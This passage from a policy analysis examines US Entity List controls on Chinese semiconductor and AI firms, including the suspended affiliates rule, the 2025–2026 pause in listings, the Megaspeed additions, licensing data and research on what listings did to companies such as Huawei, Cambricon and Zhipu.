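Under the affiliates rule, if one listed company owned 30 percent of a chip designer and another listed company owned 25 percent, the designer would face the same restrictions as its owners because their combined stake is 55 percent. Without the rule, a seller could treat the designer as an ordinary Chinese customer until BIS listed it by name. The rule would also have covered any majority-owned Inspur subsidiary from the start, without a second round of listings two years later.

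Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule added controls on 20,000 companies in China alone. That is at least 15 times the number of Chinese organisations named on the list, and none of the 20,000 would have appeared in a count of additions.

The rule applied for about six weeks. China retaliated, and after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025 and agreed a truce in the trade war, BIS suspended the rule for one year from 10 November. On 5 November 2026, four days before the suspension was due to end, BIS filed an extension to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason in the notice, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension with the truce. The rule will come back into force when the extension ends unless BIS acts again.

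### Why additions stopped after October 2025

By 26 June 2026, BIS had gone more than eight months without an addition, the longest gap since 2008. At its earlier average pace, it would have made about seven rounds of additions in that time.

The government still had companies to add when additions stopped. Reuters reported on 18 June 2026 that the interagency committee had approved more than 100 companies that Commerce had not published (carried by Malay Mail as *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, 2026). They included DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, and CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips. One source said at least 75 Chinese entities in advanced chip production, chipmaking equipment and AI had gone through the committee. If BIS had published those 75 in 2025, the year's known chip and AI total would have more than tripled, from 35 to at least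 110.

These numbers come from anonymous sources, but they are fairly specific. The sources also described other groups of companies:

- Chinese suppliers of parts for Russian drones recovered in Poland, which the committee had slated for listing
- dozens of companies identified as selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities
- makers and sellers of drones and robot dogs for the Chinese military, chosen as potential targets

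A senior State Department official had earlier accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services, and of trying to get advanced American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. A committee vote does not stop this trade, because exporters have to follow the published list.

BIS did not directly answer Reuters' questions about the gap and did not comment on DeepSeek or CXMT. In a statement, it said it used "many policy and enforcement tools, including the Entity List" every day against bad actors.

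The trade truce most likely explains why the US stopped adding Chinese firms. Koren and Spicher write that Commerce paused export control actions affecting China after the Busan meeting. Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese parties since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions.

Miller & Chevalier also mention heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown, which slowed the agency's work. Those problems may help explain why additions stopped for other countries too, but they do not explain well why listings remained unpublished after the committee had approved them. BIS also did other work during the gap. It eased controls on some civilian drones in January 2026, and in February it announced a settlement of about $252 million with the equipment maker Applied Materials over unlicensed shipments to a listed customer.

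A pause in additions also makes the existing list less useful. Koren and Spicher cite Tenco Technology Company, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. The company changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, and BIS updated the entry each time. Philip Luck of the think tank CSIS compared this work to the arcade game whack-a-mole. If BIS stops publishing updates, a renamed company or a new intermediary can keep buying, and honest suppliers may be unable to tell who they are dealing with.

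### Megaspeed and the return of additions

On 23 November 2026, BIS added the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six other companies, apparently its first additions since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) lists three of the companies in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. BIS cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users, but did not allege that any diversion had taken place. It applied a presumption of denial. Megaspeed has said its business was lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

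Commerce had already opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American officials also inspected a site with the help of Singapore's police.

The seven entries don't add to the Chinese total because none is listed under China. But one of the Singapore companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to a Reuters report that Bot Mutiny cites through CNBC. BIS did not name a parent company in the rule. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal avenues to protect its rights. Counting by ownership instead of address would therefore add one Chinese company for 2026.

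BIS appears to have made no other additions between July and early December 2026, and there is no sign that it has listed DeepSeek or CXMT. The Megaspeed rule shows that BIS was willing to add companies again where it saw a risk of chip diversion, but the rule did not name any company in China.

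## Did the listings slow Chinese chips and AI?

The listings probably made the average listed Chinese company smaller, but leading chip and AI firms still grew. How tightly a listing restricted a company depended heavily on licences, which US officials granted much more freely before 2025 than after.

### How many licences listed firms received

From 2018 to 2023, the agencies decided 3,934 licence applications that involved a listed party in China, according to BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls*. They approved two-thirds of the applications but only 38 percent of the total value, because the applications they did not approve were worth, on average, more than three times as much.

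| Outcome | Applications | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2,641 | about $335 billion | about $127 million |
| Denied, revoked or returned | 1,293 | about $545 billion | about $421 million |

The second row includes both refusals and applications that BIS returned because it could not correct serious deficiencies in them.

The $335 billion overstates the value of goods that reached listed firms. A licence generally lasts four years, and exporters estimate in advance what they will ship in that time. BIS says exporters do not fully use a substantial number of licences. The total also includes goods sold to Huawei's suppliers rather than to Huawei.

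The approval rate is also a poor guide to how strict officials were. BIS publishes the licensing policy for each listed firm, so exporters mostly apply when they have a good chance. The figures leave out sales that exporters gave up because they expected a refusal.

Huawei and SMIC, which both buy on a very large scale, dominate the data. Applications involving listed Chinese parties rose from five in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021, when they made up 28 percent of all applications for China. That year accounts for nearly $560 billion of the six-year total of $880 billion. The August 2020 rule had by then brought many ordinary foreign-made goods for Huawei under US control.

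The case-by-case licensing policies allowed a good deal of trade. The items approved for Huawei included touchscreen sensors for tablets, which Chinese suppliers also sell. BIS argues that blocking an American sale has little strategic value if the buyer can get a comparable product elsewhere. By early 2024, officials were judging SMIC's applications by the country-wide limits on advanced chip production, which presumably still allowed some sales of equipment for making older chips.

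Officials later became much stricter. BIS revoked eight more licences involving Huawei in early 2024. In the last three quarters of 2025, it granted only 16 new licences to listed companies, all for unusual situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. Under the Biden administration, it granted over 2,100, most of them for SMIC and Huawei, according to the same report. The monthly average fell from about 44 under Biden to fewer than two in 2025.

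BIS accuses the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" applications, but that is hard to reconcile with BIS's own earlier data. In 2021 the agencies turned away $337 billion in applications involving listed Chinese parties and approved $222 billion. Several hundred of the 2,641 approvals probably date from Trump's first term, since the Biden total is about 500 lower even though it includes 2024.

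The fall in 2025 is still very large, but BIS does not report how many applications to supply listed firms it received that year. Some exporters may have stopped applying. Others could ship under older licences that BIS had not revoked.

### Huawei's losses and the fines for suppliers

Huawei is the clearest example of a company damaged by a listing. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), describes how Huawei lost access to Google's services for its phones and to newer chips from the foundries TSMC and Samsung, and then lost market share. Huawei reported that its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, although part of the fall came from selling its Honor phone brand.

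The timing suggests that the listing alone did not cause most of Huawei's losses. Huawei became the world's largest smartphone maker in 2020 (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, *Securing Technological Leadership?*, 2024), about a year after it was listed. Its worst losses came after the August 2020 rule cut it off from foreign foundries. An ordinary listing, without a foreign direct product rule, would probably have done much less harm, and most listed firms have only an ordinary listing.

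Huawei also raised its research and development spending from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, according to Hayakawa and Yang (2025) in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*.

Fines give American suppliers a reason to comply with the list. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, settled for $95 million in July 2025 after supplying listed parties in China that BIS considers critical to the country's nuclear weapons programme. Applied Materials received a larger penalty, the legal maximum, in February 2026. BIS says export penalties totalled about $324 million in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. Six of the seven US export enforcement actions in 2026 up to late June involved Entity List violations, according to Koren and Spicher.

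These cases are mixed evidence, though. The fines probably deter other suppliers, but Cadence and Applied Materials had already shipped the goods.

### SMIC, Cambricon and the argument that listings backfired

In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Both companies had been on the list for years, so many people took the phone as proof that the restrictions had failed.

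But SMIC's listing had never cut it off from all advanced equipment, because suppliers might still get a licence for a machine that could also make older chips. SMIC could also buy from other countries. Crosignani and colleagues describe how listed Chinese firms bought more machines from ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto silicon. The Dutch government restricted those sales only several years later. BIS still calls the lack of alignment with other countries on chipmaking equipment a particular concern.

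The phone is therefore better evidence that licensing and allied controls had gaps than that denying equipment has no effect. SMIC was also about five years behind TSMC, which began mass production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018.

The growth of AI-chip companies on the Entity List is harder to explain away. Cambricon, added in December 2022, had revenue of 3.53 billion yuan ($530 million) in the third quarter of 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) reports that revenue and profit were both the highest for any quarter since the company went public in 2020. Hygon, a processor designer added in June 2019, had revenue of 14.96 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, up 58 percent, according to the China Securities Journal's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026).

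Direct subsidies explain little of Cambricon's profit. Its third-quarter report, *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), records 123 million yuan in one-off government grants over nine months, about 3 percent of its 3.7 billion yuan profit. The grant figure excludes regular grants and indirect help.

US policy probably explains more of the growth. Yicai Global attributes Cambricon's results to the AI boom and strong Chinese demand for domestic chips. Cambricon's listing makes its chips harder to produce, but the country-wide controls add to that demand by keeping out Nvidia's best products. In 2025 BIS also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could previously sell to China without a licence. Cambricon's revenue is therefore good evidence that it can sell chips in a market with less competition, but weak evidence that they match Nvidia's.

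Cambricon may also be worried about supply. At the end of September 2026 it held 11.7 billion yuan of inventory, more than its revenue for the previous nine months, and had paid suppliers 3 billion yuan in advance. The China Securities Journal article interprets this as a large-scale effort to lock in suppliers' capacity. Any fast-growing chip company might do the same, but Cambricon has a particular reason to because footnote 4 restricts its access to foreign foundries.

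CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that export controls as a whole have made China's push for self-sufficiency more urgent and unified, though it accepts that they limit China's access to the most advanced technology in the short term. One sign of this push is the growing market share of Chinese toolmakers. The United States listed Naura, the largest of them, only in December 2024, so that listing cannot explain its earlier growth. But the restrictions on customers such as SMIC may have helped Naura by giving those customers a reason to buy Chinese tools.

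Some companies on the Entity List have sold shares to the public, including Moore Threads in Shanghai in December 2025 and Biren and Zhipu in Hong Kong the following month. These sales are weak evidence about whether the list has slowed these companies, because it restricts exports, not investment. Investors may even expect the controls to help the companies by protecting their home market.

Trade through intermediaries is a more direct sign that the listings have failed. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the American company Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The charges do not prove it happened, and they concern exports to China generally, but listed firms can use similar routes.

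The available studies of past listings use data from 2024 or earlier, when BIS was still adding intermediaries regularly. If a list loses value when it stops growing, as Koren and Spicher argue, the effects may be weaker when BIS is not adding them regularly.

### What studies of many firms found

The largest estimated losses come from Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, a study from the research organisation MITRE. They compared changes at 149 listed companies with changes over the same years at similar companies that were not on the list, or not yet on it. Their data run from 2012 to 2024. On average, a listing reduced:

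- revenue by 58 percent
- cash holdings by 51 percent
- total assets by 36 percent
- employment by 33 percent

Listed firms' revenue was 35 percent lower one year after listing and 82 percent lower after five, though the five-year figure covers only firms listed before 2020. Electronics and computer companies lost revenue faster than others. Albertson and colleagues found no significant change in profit or in the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a company can meet its debts.

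These results are hard to apply to China's chip leaders. Companies in the sample averaged about 700 million yuan in revenue and 637 employees before they were listed, while Hygon took in more than 20 times that much revenue in nine months of 2026. Albertson and colleagues also needed at least three years of data after each listing, which excludes any company that BIS added after 2022 and any that closed soon after it was listed. The finding on solvency therefore covers only companies that survived, so it does not show that listings rarely put companies out of business.

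The World Bank study found a smaller effect on innovation. Cao and colleagues matched 182 listed firms to patent records and estimated the effect of listings made from 2013 to 2019. Listed firms' patent applications fell by 9.9 percent compared with similar unlisted firms, or by 14 percent when weighted by citations. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, and firms that already had many patents lost less. This suggests that part of the damage came from losing research partners rather than chips or equipment.

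Listings seem to have raised Chinese companies' R&D intensity, which is R&D spending relative to company size, but at least some of this apparent boost to innovation may come from shrinking assets. In *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that a listing raised R&D intensity by 16.58 percent in the following year, partly through government subsidies. Hayakawa and Yang examined spending and size separately, using data from 2015 to 2022, and found no significant change in R&D spending but a clear fall in total assets. If a company spends 10 million yuan on research and its assets shrink from 100 million to 80 million, its R&D intensity rises from 10 to 12.5 percent without any extra research.

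In a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani and colleagues looked at 156 US suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had added to the Entity List or two related lists. The suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent more than expected within 20 days, a loss of about $857 million in market value for the average company and $130 billion in total. Over the next three years, their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent compared with similar exporters to China. They did not find enough new customers to replace those they had lost.

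The same study shows that American suppliers stopped selling to the listed firms, as the policy intended. But the listed firms found new suppliers in China, so their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Non-American companies that already supplied them also earned more. The effect of listings may therefore fade, though the data do not show whether the replacements were as good as the American products, which is what matters most for advanced chips.

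### Why the effect of a listing is hard to isolate

BIS often lists a firm because it is advancing quickly in a technology that worries US officials, and such a firm might have grown much faster than its competitors if BIS had left it alone. Researchers try to account for this by matching listed firms with similar unlisted ones and checking that the two groups followed the same trends before the listings. But past revenue and patents may not reveal a promising chip that is still in development. If BIS knew about the chip and the researchers did not, they would underestimate the damage.

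The listings may also have affected the comparison firms. Crosignani and colleagues found that after one Chinese customer was listed, American suppliers ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 percent more often. Cao and colleagues found a modest fall in patents at unlisted Chinese firms in the same fields as listed ones. If the comparison firms also lost business, the gap between them and the listed firms understates the harm. But some unlisted firms may have taken customers from listed competitors, which would make the gap overstate it.

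Since October 2022, country-wide controls have restricted many of the same goods as the listings, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. The World Bank study largely avoids this problem because it covers listings only up to 2019, but it therefore cannot measure the effect of listing AI-chip companies such as Cambricon or Biren.

Chinese subsidies and American licences both reduced the effect of listings. Hayakawa and Yang found that firms facing a presumption of denial received more government money after they were listed. Firms with case-by-case review built up larger inventories, probably to prepare for tighter rules. A small measured effect could therefore mean that a listing did little harm, that subsidies offset the harm, or that the United States kept licensing the sales.

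### Zhipu and DeepSeek

Zhipu and DeepSeek seem a natural comparison. Both are Chinese developers of large language models subject to the country-wide controls, but BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025 and apparently has not listed DeepSeek. In 2024, BIS described the country-wide controls as "more durable and effective" than relying only on named companies and individual licences.

But DeepSeek released its best-known models, V3 and R1, in December 2024 and January 2025. It had developed both before Zhipu's listing could affect the two companies differently, so the models' success does not show that staying off the list helped DeepSeek. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that both models relied on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US limits. DeepSeek's progress is therefore better evidence about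 the country-wide controls and their original threshold than about the Entity List.

Zhipu sold shares a year after it was put on the Entity List, so an AI developer on the list can stay in business and attract investors. The sale does not show whether Zhipu has had to pay more for computing power or train smaller models than it wanted. To measure that, researchers would need to know how much computing power each company could use before and after January 2025. Even then, a difference between the two companies could have many other causes, including their different owners and finances.

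DeepSeek may also feel some effects of a listing already. American suppliers have tended to drop even Chinese customers that nobody had singled out, so they will probably be especially careful with a company whose unpublished listing has been in the news.
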